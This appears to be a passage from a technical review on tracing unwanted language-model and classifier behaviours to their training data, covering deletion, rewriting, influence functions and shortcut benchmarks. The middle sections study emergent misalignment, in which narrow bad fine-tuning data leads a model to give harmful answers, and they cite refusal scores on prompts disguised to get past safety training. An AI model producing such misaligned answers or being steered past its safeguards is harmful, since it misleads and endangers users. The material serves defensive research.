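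Any difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. What remains is specific to Tülu 3, and Murray and colleagues attribute it to that model's data. The comparison does not fully support this attribution, because Tülu 3 was built on Llama 3.1 and the two models therefore also differ in their pretraining. A version of Tülu 3 fine-tuned without the extraction exercises would be a closer control.

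These tests show that Tülu 3 depends on LaTeX and on the layout, but not which training examples caused this. The same limit applies to every probe in this section, including those that erase activations. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly state that their explanations do not cover the training data. Gemma may have learned to rely on names like `max` and `min` from code in pretraining, from fine-tuning examples or from both, and renaming the parameters would give the same result in each case.

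Repeating a probe on models saved at different stages of training can narrow down the possible causes. Murray and colleagues did this for three other cues in Tülu 3. All three effects were present after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages strengthened some and weakened others without a clear pattern. This suggests which stage produced the effects, but not which dataset within that stage. Murray and colleagues describe the link to particular data as a correlation until someone changes the data and retrains the model, as they did for the invention questions.

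## Deleting or rewriting the suspected data and training again

In a *remove-and-retrain test*, the developer deletes the suspected examples, trains again from the same starting point and checks whether the behaviour is still there. This is the strongest test of a diagnosis about data because it measures the actual effect of removing the examples, including effects that influence scores leave out, such as interactions between examples. Repeating pretraining is rarely practical, but many fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat.

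### The random-deletion control

Deleting examples also gives the model less training. If training strengthens a habit, less training may weaken it, regardless of which examples were deleted. The developer therefore needs another run that leaves out the same number of examples, chosen at random. As with the matched control described earlier, only the difference between the targeted run and this random one is evidence for the diagnosis.

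Two runs can also differ by chance, so it helps to delete several random sets and see how much the results vary. The remaining examples should also stay in the same order. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, leave the suspected examples in place but discard their gradients, so every other example still reaches the model at the same step. They also run the opposite test, duplicating the suspected examples to see whether the behaviour develops faster.

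If targeted deletion does no better than random deletion, the diagnosis may be wrong. Alternatively, the remaining data may contain enough similar examples to keep the habit going, as with the nine identical points discussed earlier, or the model may have had the habit before this stage of training began.

### Two habits that Tülu 3 lost

The questions about false inventions in Tülu 3's data belong to coconot, a set of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back when users are wrong. Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying how many of these questions they kept and how many questions about true inventions, with ordinary answers, they added. Deleting questions about false inventions and adding questions about true ones each made the models deny true facts less often. Since one fix removes data and the other adds it, the amount of training can't explain the improvement.

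The fix also did little harm to the models' ability to reject false claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of them, including the versions trained without the 250 examples meant to teach this. Leaving out the rest of coconot lowered the rate at which models denied true facts, so the habit seems to have come from the wider dataset as well as from those 250 examples.

Tülu 3 also tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and the phrase appears in the answers to 93% of the two-part problems. When Murray and colleagues kept the problems but cut the phrase from every answer, the trained model never used it. Models trained on a mixture of answers with and without the phrase used it at intermediate rates. A cause spread over 100,000 examples can be as easy to remove as one spread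 over 250 if a text search finds all of them.

### Emergent misalignment as a test of deletion

Other bad data has effects that a text search would miss. For example, in *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code makes a model give harmful or malicious answers on unrelated subjects. This is a useful test of attribution tools because the experimenters know which data caused the behaviour, even though the answers need not resemble that data.

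Rosser and Lee ran such a test for *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then asked it eight questions 100 times each. GPT-4o judged 18.7% of the answers misaligned. Four tools each chose 6,000 examples to delete:

- EK-FAC, the approximate influence function described earlier.
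- A linear probe, trained to separate the activations of synthetic responses that show the behaviour from those that show its opposite.
- An activation method, which looks for training examples whose activations shifted during fine-tuning in the same direction as those for questions that bring out the behaviour.
- A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each training example and scored it from −5 to 5 for how much it could reinforce the behaviour.

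| How the 6,000 deleted examples were chosen | Harmful examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Random deletion left the mixture half harmful, yet misaligned answers fell by 4.8 percentage points, presumably because the model trained on half as much data. EK-FAC reduced them by 6.6 points, only 1.8 points more than random deletion. Without this control, EK-FAC would seem more effective than it was.

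Deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest removed 191 more harmful examples than using the activation method's ranking, but left twice as much misalignment. Chance may explain some of this, but some harmful examples probably do more damage than others. If so, the share of planted examples near the top of a ranking imperfectly predicts how much deleting the top-ranked examples will reduce the unwanted behaviour.

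The judge did best because it can recognise bad advice from its meaning. It doesn't use the gradients or activations of the model being trained, so it gives an example the same score whichever model will train on it and can't account for what that model has already learned. The developer must also be able to describe the behaviour to the judge. When scoring several behaviours, the judge takes the most resources, followed by EK-FAC, and the probe takes far fewer than either.

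Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to make influence functions better at finding causes of this kind. A standard influence function asks which examples made one particular response more likely, so it can favour examples that share incidental words with that response. They replace the response with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". If $f_v(x)$ measures how strongly the activations on input $x$ point in that direction, the score in the sign convention used earlier is

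$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that giving example $z$ more weight should strengthen the trait.

To test Concept Influence, a method for ranking training examples by their effect on a behaviour, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. Some runs deleted the highest-ranked examples and others deleted the same number of the lowest-ranked, which controlled for the amount of data. Deleting the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the model's "evil" score in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. With insecure code, training on the full mixture produced an "evil" score of only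 about 1 out of 100. Training on just the examples ranked most harmful raised it to about 10, so the harmless half had been diluting the effect.

A much simpler method ranks examples by how far their activations point along $v$. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 20 minutes. It was competitive when the bad data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely to pick out the examples with wrong arithmetic.

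Kowal and colleagues also used real conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset in which 2–3% of the messages are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the simple method ranked safest also produced an instruction-following score of 67, so the other 95% added nothing to that score. The "evil" score was lower, at 0.8, but some of the difference may come from training on less data, since harmfulness rose with the number of examples.

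### Deleting the images behind a shortcut

In the bird example, balancing the groups by deletion left only 20 of 200 photos. *Better than Balancing* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2023) argues that so much deletion is often unnecessary, because some examples contribute far more than others to a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a method and tests it on three image tasks and one text task.

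D3M needs a small validation set with group labels, but no group labels for the training data. It uses TRAK, averaged over 100 models, to estimate how much each training example $i$ helps or harms each group $g$. If $\tau_g(i)$ is that estimate and $\ell_g$ is the classifier's current loss on the group, the example's overall score is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_g(i)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

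D3M gives more weight to groups on which the classifier does badly. If two groups have losses of 2 and 0.2, their weights are 0.86 and 0.14. A photo that harms the worse group by 0.1 and helps the other by 0.3 then scores $-0.086+0.042$, or about −0.04. D3M deletes every example with a negative score, including this one, even though it helps one group more than it harms the other.

The table compares worst-group accuracy after standard training, balancing by deletion, and D3M. Auto-D3M is a version of D3M that estimates the groups by searching for validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training data.

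| Task | Standard training | Balancing | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: is a face old or young? | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebA: is the hair blond? | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

On the age task, balancing deleted 2.4 times as many images as D3M and helped less, so a smaller dataset can't explain D3M's success. These results also qualify the earlier point that deletion makes less sense when a correlation runs through a whole dataset. Deletion can still work if a minority of the examples cause most of the harm, even when every label is correct.

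A classifier that relies on a shortcut may also distort the attribution scores calculated from it. *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution* (Shubham, Sastry and Ap, 2026) shows that spurious features can influence attribution methods based on the neural tangent kernel, which approximate a network by a linear model of its gradients. In the bird example, such a method might rank photos highly just because they contain water. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) similarly finds that widely used scores for selecting training subsets depend largely on spurious features.

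Shubham and colleagues' remedy is to name the cue. They take a description of it from existing metadata, or have a model that handles both images and text annotate a small validation set. They then delete training images that match the description and also have harmful attribution scores. This improved average and worst-group accuracy and beat earlier methods that used attribution alone. The scores add information that the description lacks, because an image can show water without being harmful. D3M may already have some protection against misleading scores, since it measures harm separately for the groups in which the cue misleads.

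### Deletion that only delays a behaviour

In the examples so far, researchers checked the behaviour after retraining. Chen and colleagues followed it during training and found that deleting data can postpone a behaviour without preventing it. They studied *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

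They calculated the influence of training examples on these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They replaced the test loss with a measure of each head's behaviour and used only the gradients of that head's parameters. The highest-ranked examples were highly repetitive: LaTeX, XML, database rows and strings of repeated nonsense. Discarding the gradients of at most 10% of the examples, chosen by influence, delayed or weakened the heads during the period when they normally develop. Duplicating those examples made the heads develop faster. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect.

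A further test also supports the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top-ranked examples and write programs to generate new examples. Adding these synthetic examples raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% at the end of the training interval.

However, the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples. They continued to develop even when the researchers discarded 95% of the examples at random. Chen and colleagues call the influential examples necessary, but their results show only that these examples affect how quickly the heads form. They describe the heads as a "collective property" of the training distribution. A developer who deletes the top-ranked examples and checks an early checkpoint could wrongly conclude that the deletion prevented the behaviour when it only delayed it.

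### Seven habits that survived deletion

After their test with financial advice, Rosser and Lee applied the same tools to habits that ordinary fine-tuning had produced. They started from OLMo 3 7B after *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and examples of reasoning. To keep retraining manageable, they used about 25,000 examples, which is 1% of the published fine-tuning set. They also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

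They looked for differences between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models, partly with the search tool SURF, and settled on seven habits:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical theories such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
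- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each habit, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. Each attribution tool then ranked all 25,000 examples. They deleted the top 10%, retrained the model and tested it again, then did the same with the top 25%. Each time, they compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random examples.

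None of the tools generally beat random deletion, with refusal the only clear exception. Rosser and Lee also deleted progressively more of the data for the habit of presenting both sides, in the order the judge ranked it. The habit declined, but just as fast as when they deleted data at random.

The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the training examples, or roughly 50, combine the word "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern". Each tool deleted at least 2,500 examples, about fifty times that number, yet deleting the top 10% did not reduce the habit at all. The tools may have missed some of those 50, so deleting them with a keyword search would have been a more direct test. The judge's instructions also may not have suited every habit. Its instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for signs such as deference and hedging, which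 have little to do with bold text.

However, a poor ranking can't explain the bold text result, because Rosser and Lee also ran a test that didn't use a ranking. They removed every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

In one case, the fine-tuning seems to have largely failed after deletion guided by the probe. The model mentioned ethical theories much less, which looked like a success, but it also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other habits. A random-deletion control doesn't rule out this kind of false success, so the developer also has to check that behaviours unrelated to the diagnosis have stayed the same.

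The evidence on refusal is stronger because Rosser and Lee tested both removing the suspected data and adding it. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems refused no more often than the mid-trained model. When they added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the model refused more often, and more than the model trained on the full dataset without the top 10%.

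### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning *elicits* them rather than *teaching* them through its examples. It might do this by making the model act as an assistant more consistently, for instance. If so, almost any assistant-like data could bring out the whole collection of habits, and deleting the examples that display one of them would do little to remove it.

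Several results support this. Fine-tuning only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, produced most of the habits, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. The mid-training data had also included Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, which OLMo 3's developers later adapted for part of their own set.

Rosser and Lee also looked for the habits directly in the mid-trained model. This model often wanders off the subject, so a simple comparison understates how much it has in common with the fine-tuned one. To correct for this, they tried starting its reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, counting only the answers that a user could have accepted from an assistant. These adjustments moved its scores closer to the fine-tuned model's for most habits and closed the gap for some. Clear gaps remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal,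 and starting with "Okay," did not increase refusal at all. In another test, they cut off a response from the published fine-tuned model just before a habit appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model usually showed the habit too, except for validating feelings and refusal, so fine-tuning seems to have taught those two.

But if fine-tuning taught the model to validate feelings, elicitation can't explain why deletion failed to remove that habit. As an alternative, Rosser and Lee consider diffuse teaching, in which very many examples each contribute a little, including many that don't visibly display the habit. Diffuse teaching also predicts that targeted deletion will do no better than random deletion, and it could explain why coding problems produce habits unrelated to code. The deletion results alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

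These explanations are easier to separate in a model that has had less opportunity to learn the habits. Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment with OLMo 3 as it was before mid-training, which required four times as much fine-tuning to produce a coherent assistant. Targeted deletion worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings when they deleted 10% of the data. Training on code alone also left a larger gap in the habits than it had with the mid-trained model. Both results support elicitation as part of the explanation. But most of the habits still appeared, so they must have come from pretraining or from signals spread across the fine-tuning data.

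The small training set-up limits how far these conclusions extend. The researchers counted 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers as usable assistant responses, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published one. A full fine-tuning run uses a hundred times as much data and could teach habits that this short run only elicited. Deletion might then work better, or there might be more redundant examples to find. With 100 questions per habit, small advantages over random deletion would also be hard to detect.

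The contrast with Tülu 3 still suggests a check to run before deleting any data. Both "I hope it is correct" and bold markers are easy to find and remove, but only the phrase disappeared from the model's answers. Bold text is common in the data that language models see before fine-tuning, but a model is unlikely to have learned from that data to end two-part mathematics problems with that phrase. A developer can prompt the model from before fine-tuning to act as an assistant and see whether it already has the habit. If it does, the fine-tuning data may be the wrong place to look for the cause.

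### Rewriting instead of deleting

Deleting an example removes what the model learned from it but doesn't show the model what to do instead. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, compared deletion with rewriting on the same examples. The behaviour studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

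Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3's data. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their predicted effect on 300 separate questions for which the right response was to abstain. They then took 1,600 examples, 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. The "helpful" set should strengthen abstention and the "harmful" set should weaken it. They either deleted a set, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and replaced the answers. The replacements came from 80 standard ways of declining to answer, to strengthen abstention, or 20 standard ways of agreeing to help, to weaken it. They also applied each treatment to random examples as a control.

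Deleting or doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the weight or number of examples did not produce a clear pattern. Rewriting them worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers as abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
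|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the "harmful" set raised abstention by 16.4 points. Rewriting randomly chosen examples accounts for 3.3 of those points, and the remaining 13.1 come from the choice of examples. The model also abstained more often when it should have answered. The share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

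Influence functions were therefore useful for choosing what to rewrite, even though deleting the same examples achieved little. This is probably because both ends of the ranking contained many questions related to unanswerability. One "helpful" example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the answer declines to give. One "harmful" example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer compares them anyway. The ranking identified questions where abstention was at issue, but the sign of the score predicted the effect of deletion poorly.

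This makes rewriting a better fix than deletion in this setting, but a weaker test of the diagnosis. If deleting an example removes a habit, the example was contributing to it. But if replacing its answer with an abstention increases abstention, the new answer may be entirely responsible, whatever the old one had taught. Rewriting can also fail, as when Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers. They removed only the markers from each answer, whereas Luo and colleagues replaced whole answers with direct examples of the behaviour they wanted.

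A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, shows why rewriting needs a random control as much as deletion does. OLMo2-7B originally had a safety score of 79.2% on harmful prompts disguised to get past safety training. Deleting the "helpful" examples left it at 78.4%. Rewriting their answers as refusals raised it to 88.0%, compared with 79.5% for random examples, so the choice of examples mattered. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers with agreement to help, the score fell to 33.4% for the "helpful" set and 34.6% for a random one, so almost any 1,600 examples would have done the same damage. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals also had a drawback, since the model's score on XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless questions, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

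For OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with other ways of choosing examples to rewrite for abstention, including TRAK, gradient similarity and a linear probe. Rewriting the examples EK-FAC chose had the largest lasting effect. A ranking calculated on this small model usually beat random selection on the three larger models too, which could greatly reduce the computation the method needs. All these methods chose among questions already in the training set, so the comparison doesn't show whether 1,600 newly written unanswerable questions, with suitable answers, would have worked as well without any attribution.

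## What it is worth to know the cue: image and text benchmarks

Developers in the experiments above had to find the cause before they could act on it. In image benchmarks such as Waterbirds, the makers have already recorded the cue for every photo. Comparing the accuracy of training methods that use those records, try to infer them, or ignore them gives an estimate of how much a correct diagnosis improves accuracy. The estimate is generous, because few developers with a failing model have a correct cue label for every example.

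Waterbirds has 4,795 training photos, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the other standard image benchmark, the model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair. The cue is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. MultiNLI is the usual text equivalent. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the cue is a negation word such as "never", which is much more common in the contradictions.

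### Three ways to train on the same photos

Ordinary training ignores the cue and minimises the average loss. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, uses the cue label of every training example. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test it. The developer first sorts the examples into groups by label and cue, then looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L(z_i,\theta)$$

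where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. In practice, each training step updates the model on all the groups but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. Suppose one rule for the 200 bird photos looks at the background and is right 95% of the time, while another looks at the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group. Ordinary training favours the background rule. Group DRO favours the bird rule, because the background rule fails completely on the exceptions.

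But knowing the cue doesn't help if the network can memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks both ways, once until they fitted the training data almost perfectly and once stopping early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, early stop | Group DRO, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
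| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training on CelebA, 162,770 correct cue labels did not improve worst-group accuracy. Training loss was already close to zero in every group, so Group DRO, which uses the labels to reweight the groups, had nothing to correct. Stopping early prevents the model from memorising every example, so it gets some wrong. Under ordinary training these errors fall mainly in the rare groups, whereas Group DRO keeps accuracy on those groups high. When each method uses whichever schedule suits it better, the labels raise worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

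Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), needs cue labels for fewer examples. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the developer trains a network as usual, assembles a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group, and retrains only the final layer on it. The method assumes that the earlier layers have learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, and that the final layer merely relies too much on the background. It works best when the small dataset contains photos that were not used in the original training.

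Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to infer which examples are the exceptions. The developer trains a first model for a limited number of steps and collects the set $E$ of training examples it still gets wrong. A second model then minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}L(z_i,\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}L(z_i,\theta)$$

which amounts to showing each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times. If the first model relies on the background, it gets the 10 exceptions among the 200 bird photos wrong, and setting $\lambda=19$ balances the groups. But $E$ contains every photo the first model got wrong for any reason, including blurred and mislabelled ones. And if the first model trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and $E$ is empty.

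On four image and text tasks, *Just Train Twice* reports an average worst-group accuracy 16.2 points higher than with ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to Group DRO. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, ran all these methods with the same network and optimiser. The methods date from 2019 to 2023, so the figures below are historical baselines, not the best current results. UrbanCars has two cues, the background and an object that often appears next to the car. In Spawrious the cue is the background, which is paired with the classes either one-to-one or many-to-many.

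| Historical baseline | Use of the cue in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ignores it | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| JTT | Infers it from errors | 80.6% | 49.8% | 71.2% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Group DRO | Label for every example | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | Labels for a balanced set | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

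Both methods that use cue labels beat ordinary training on every benchmark. JTT recovers 85% of Group DRO's gain on UrbanCars, about half on Waterbirds and only 12% on CelebA. On Spawrious it does worse than ordinary training. Inferring the cue from errors is therefore much less dependable than the original 75% figure suggests, although more careful tuning might have helped JTT here.

### Labels that only choose the settings

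JTT trains without cue labels, but its developers used them to choose the length of the first run, $\lambda$ and the strength of regularisation. They compared settings by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with cue labels, and they call these labels essential. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead would tend to favour those that changed the model least, because JTT's average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of ordinary training.

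Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, removed the cue labels from this step too, choosing all settings by accuracy on the worst-performing class, which requires only ordinary class labels. Their own method, ShortcutProbe, looks for a cue inside the trained network. If the network classifies both waterbirds and some landbirds as "waterbird", whatever those photos have in common cannot be what defines a waterbird. ShortcutProbe therefore finds a small set of directions in the network's representations that is enough by itself to produce the shared answer. It then retrains the last layer to classify correctly from the full representation and incorrectly from those directions alone.

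For comparison, Zheng and colleagues retrained the last layer using class labels instead of group labels. This method does not look for a cue and uses the same held-out data as ShortcutProbe, so it is close to a matched control. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, with patients' race and sex as cues. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the cues are mentions of demographic groups.

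| Method, no cue labels anywhere | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 40.6% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| Last-layer retraining with class labels | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 79.9% |

On CelebA, JTT does worse than ordinary training when it is tuned without cue labels. ShortcutProbe does best on all five benchmarks, but most of its advantage over ordinary training doesn't depend on finding a cue. On CheXpert it gains 53 points, but retraining with class labels alone gains 51. On Waterbirds the two methods differ by half a point, well within the variation between runs. The search for a cue seems to contribute a lot only on CelebA, where ShortcutProbe leads by 11 points.

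Another test by Zheng and colleagues supports this. They replaced the directions that ShortcutProbe had found with random ones, and the method still improved worst-group accuracy on CheXpert. Some of the benefit probably comes from discouraging the last layer from relying on any small set of directions. In Alavi's runs, ShortcutProbe reached 88.5% on UrbanCars, more than either method that used cue labels, but it did not improve results on Spawrious.

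### When there are only eight exceptions

Researchers often develop these methods on datasets with hundreds of exceptions. In a reproducibility study from April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five methods with far fewer. They built two versions of four image datasets, one with the cue tied to both classes and the other with it tied to a single class. Each version had 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each rare group. For a ninth condition, they used a naturally biased set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which the follicle's size is the cue for its stage of growth. In every condition, they trained a small network from scratch in the ordinary way and then tried to correct it.

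Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested two methods that estimate a direction for the cue in the network's representations. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), combines diagnosis and repair:

1. An image generator changes each photo just enough to flip the network's answer.
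2. A teacher judges whether the right answer has changed too.
3. If it has not, the network was responding to something irrelevant, so the altered photo joins the training set under its original label.
4. The network trains further on the enlarged set.

The table averages Delzer and Bender's results over the nine conditions. The first four correction methods had true cue labels.

| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
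|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine conditions, but the comparison favours it. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a model trained on unbiased data, and the other methods had no such teacher. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. The method failed on one version of a tumour dataset, where its worst-group accuracy was 36.2%, against 42.1% for the uncorrected network, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

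Last-layer retraining did so poorly largely because the network had already memorised the training photos. For most conditions the balanced set contained 32 of these photos, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before retraining began. Retraining helped much more on the follicle images, where the balanced set had 372 photos and the network still got some wrong. CFKD avoids the problem by generating new exceptions.

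Delzer and Bender also replaced the true cue labels with ones inferred using SpRAy, which groups images by which parts influenced the network's answer. A person then has to inspect the groups and decide which ones reflect a cue. This produced usable labels in only five of the nine conditions, and nearly perfect ones only for a toy dataset in which the cue was the brightness of the background. In the hair-colour task, SpRAy grouped celebrities by background colour instead of gender. On the follicle images, inferred labels lowered the average accuracy across groups from 82.7% to 76.1% for last-layer retraining and from 79.8% to 68.8% for RR-ClArC. Correcting the network using RR-ClArC with partly wrong labels was therefore worse than leaving it uncorrected, which gave 72.5%.

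Choosing settings was just as difficult. When a rare group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a long search over settings will find some that get both right by luck. In one version of the hair-colour task, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied near the start of the network, but best on the test images when applied in the middle. This was less of a problem for methods with few settings, such as Group DRO.

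The medical benchmark by Müller and Berens helps separate the effect of having cue labels from the effect of using them well. Every model in it, including the baseline, learned to predict both the diagnosis and the cue. The baseline had a cue label for every image, but nothing in its training was designed to keep the cue out of its diagnosis. The two labels matched in 95% of the training cases, and the hardest test reversed this relationship. The table gives AUROC on that test, where guessing would score 50%.

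| Method | Digits, cue: line thickness | Chest X-rays, cue: sex | Eye scans, cue: artificial filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Separating the cue internally | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Both | 98% | 85% | 98% |

The separation method here uses distance correlation to penalize statistical dependence between the part of the representation used for the diagnosis and the part used for the cue. Rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations, accounts for almost all of the improvement on the X-rays. Another separation method, based on mutual information, did as well on the X-rays without any rebalancing.

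The benefit also depended on the strength of the correlation. On the digits, no method gained much over the baseline when the labels matched in 85% of cases or fewer. Most methods gained 5 to 10 points at 95%, and the best methods gained 25 to 30 points at 98%. A developer who measures a weak correlation may reasonably decide that the diagnosis is not worth acting on.

### Training on influence scores

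The methods so far use attribution scores to find a cue, if they use them at all. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, made the scores part of the training objective. If a text classifier ignores a cue, then training examples with the cue and without it should have about the same influence on its answers. Their method, influence tuning, picks a probe example $z$, a few training examples $a_i$ with the same label and the same cue, and a few examples $b_i$ with the same label but a different cue. It then reduces

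$$J=\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal I(a_i,z)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal I(b_i,z)\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the cosine similarity between two examples' gradients. Training alternates between steps that reduce $J$ and ordinary fine-tuning steps. A faster version, embedding tuning, compares the network's final representations of the examples instead of their full gradients.

Han and Tsvetkov tested both on BERT. In one task, the model had to tell short sentences from long ones, and the word "Negative" or "Positive" at the start matched the answer in 90% of the training examples. In the other, it had to recognise whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the order of "the" and "a" matched the answer 99.7% of the time. The cues were much less reliable in the test data. The alternative was adversarial training, which penalises a network if a second classifier can recover the cue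 from its representations.

| Method | Sentence length | Main verb |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning on data without the cue | 85.0% | – |

Feeding attribution back into training clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that attribution was needed. Influence tuning requires knowing the cue for the examples it samples, and a developer who knows that could also rebalance the data or use Group DRO. Han and Tsvetkov tested neither. On the sentence-length task, deleting the telltale word worked best. Embedding tuning, which compares only representations, did about as well as influence tuning.

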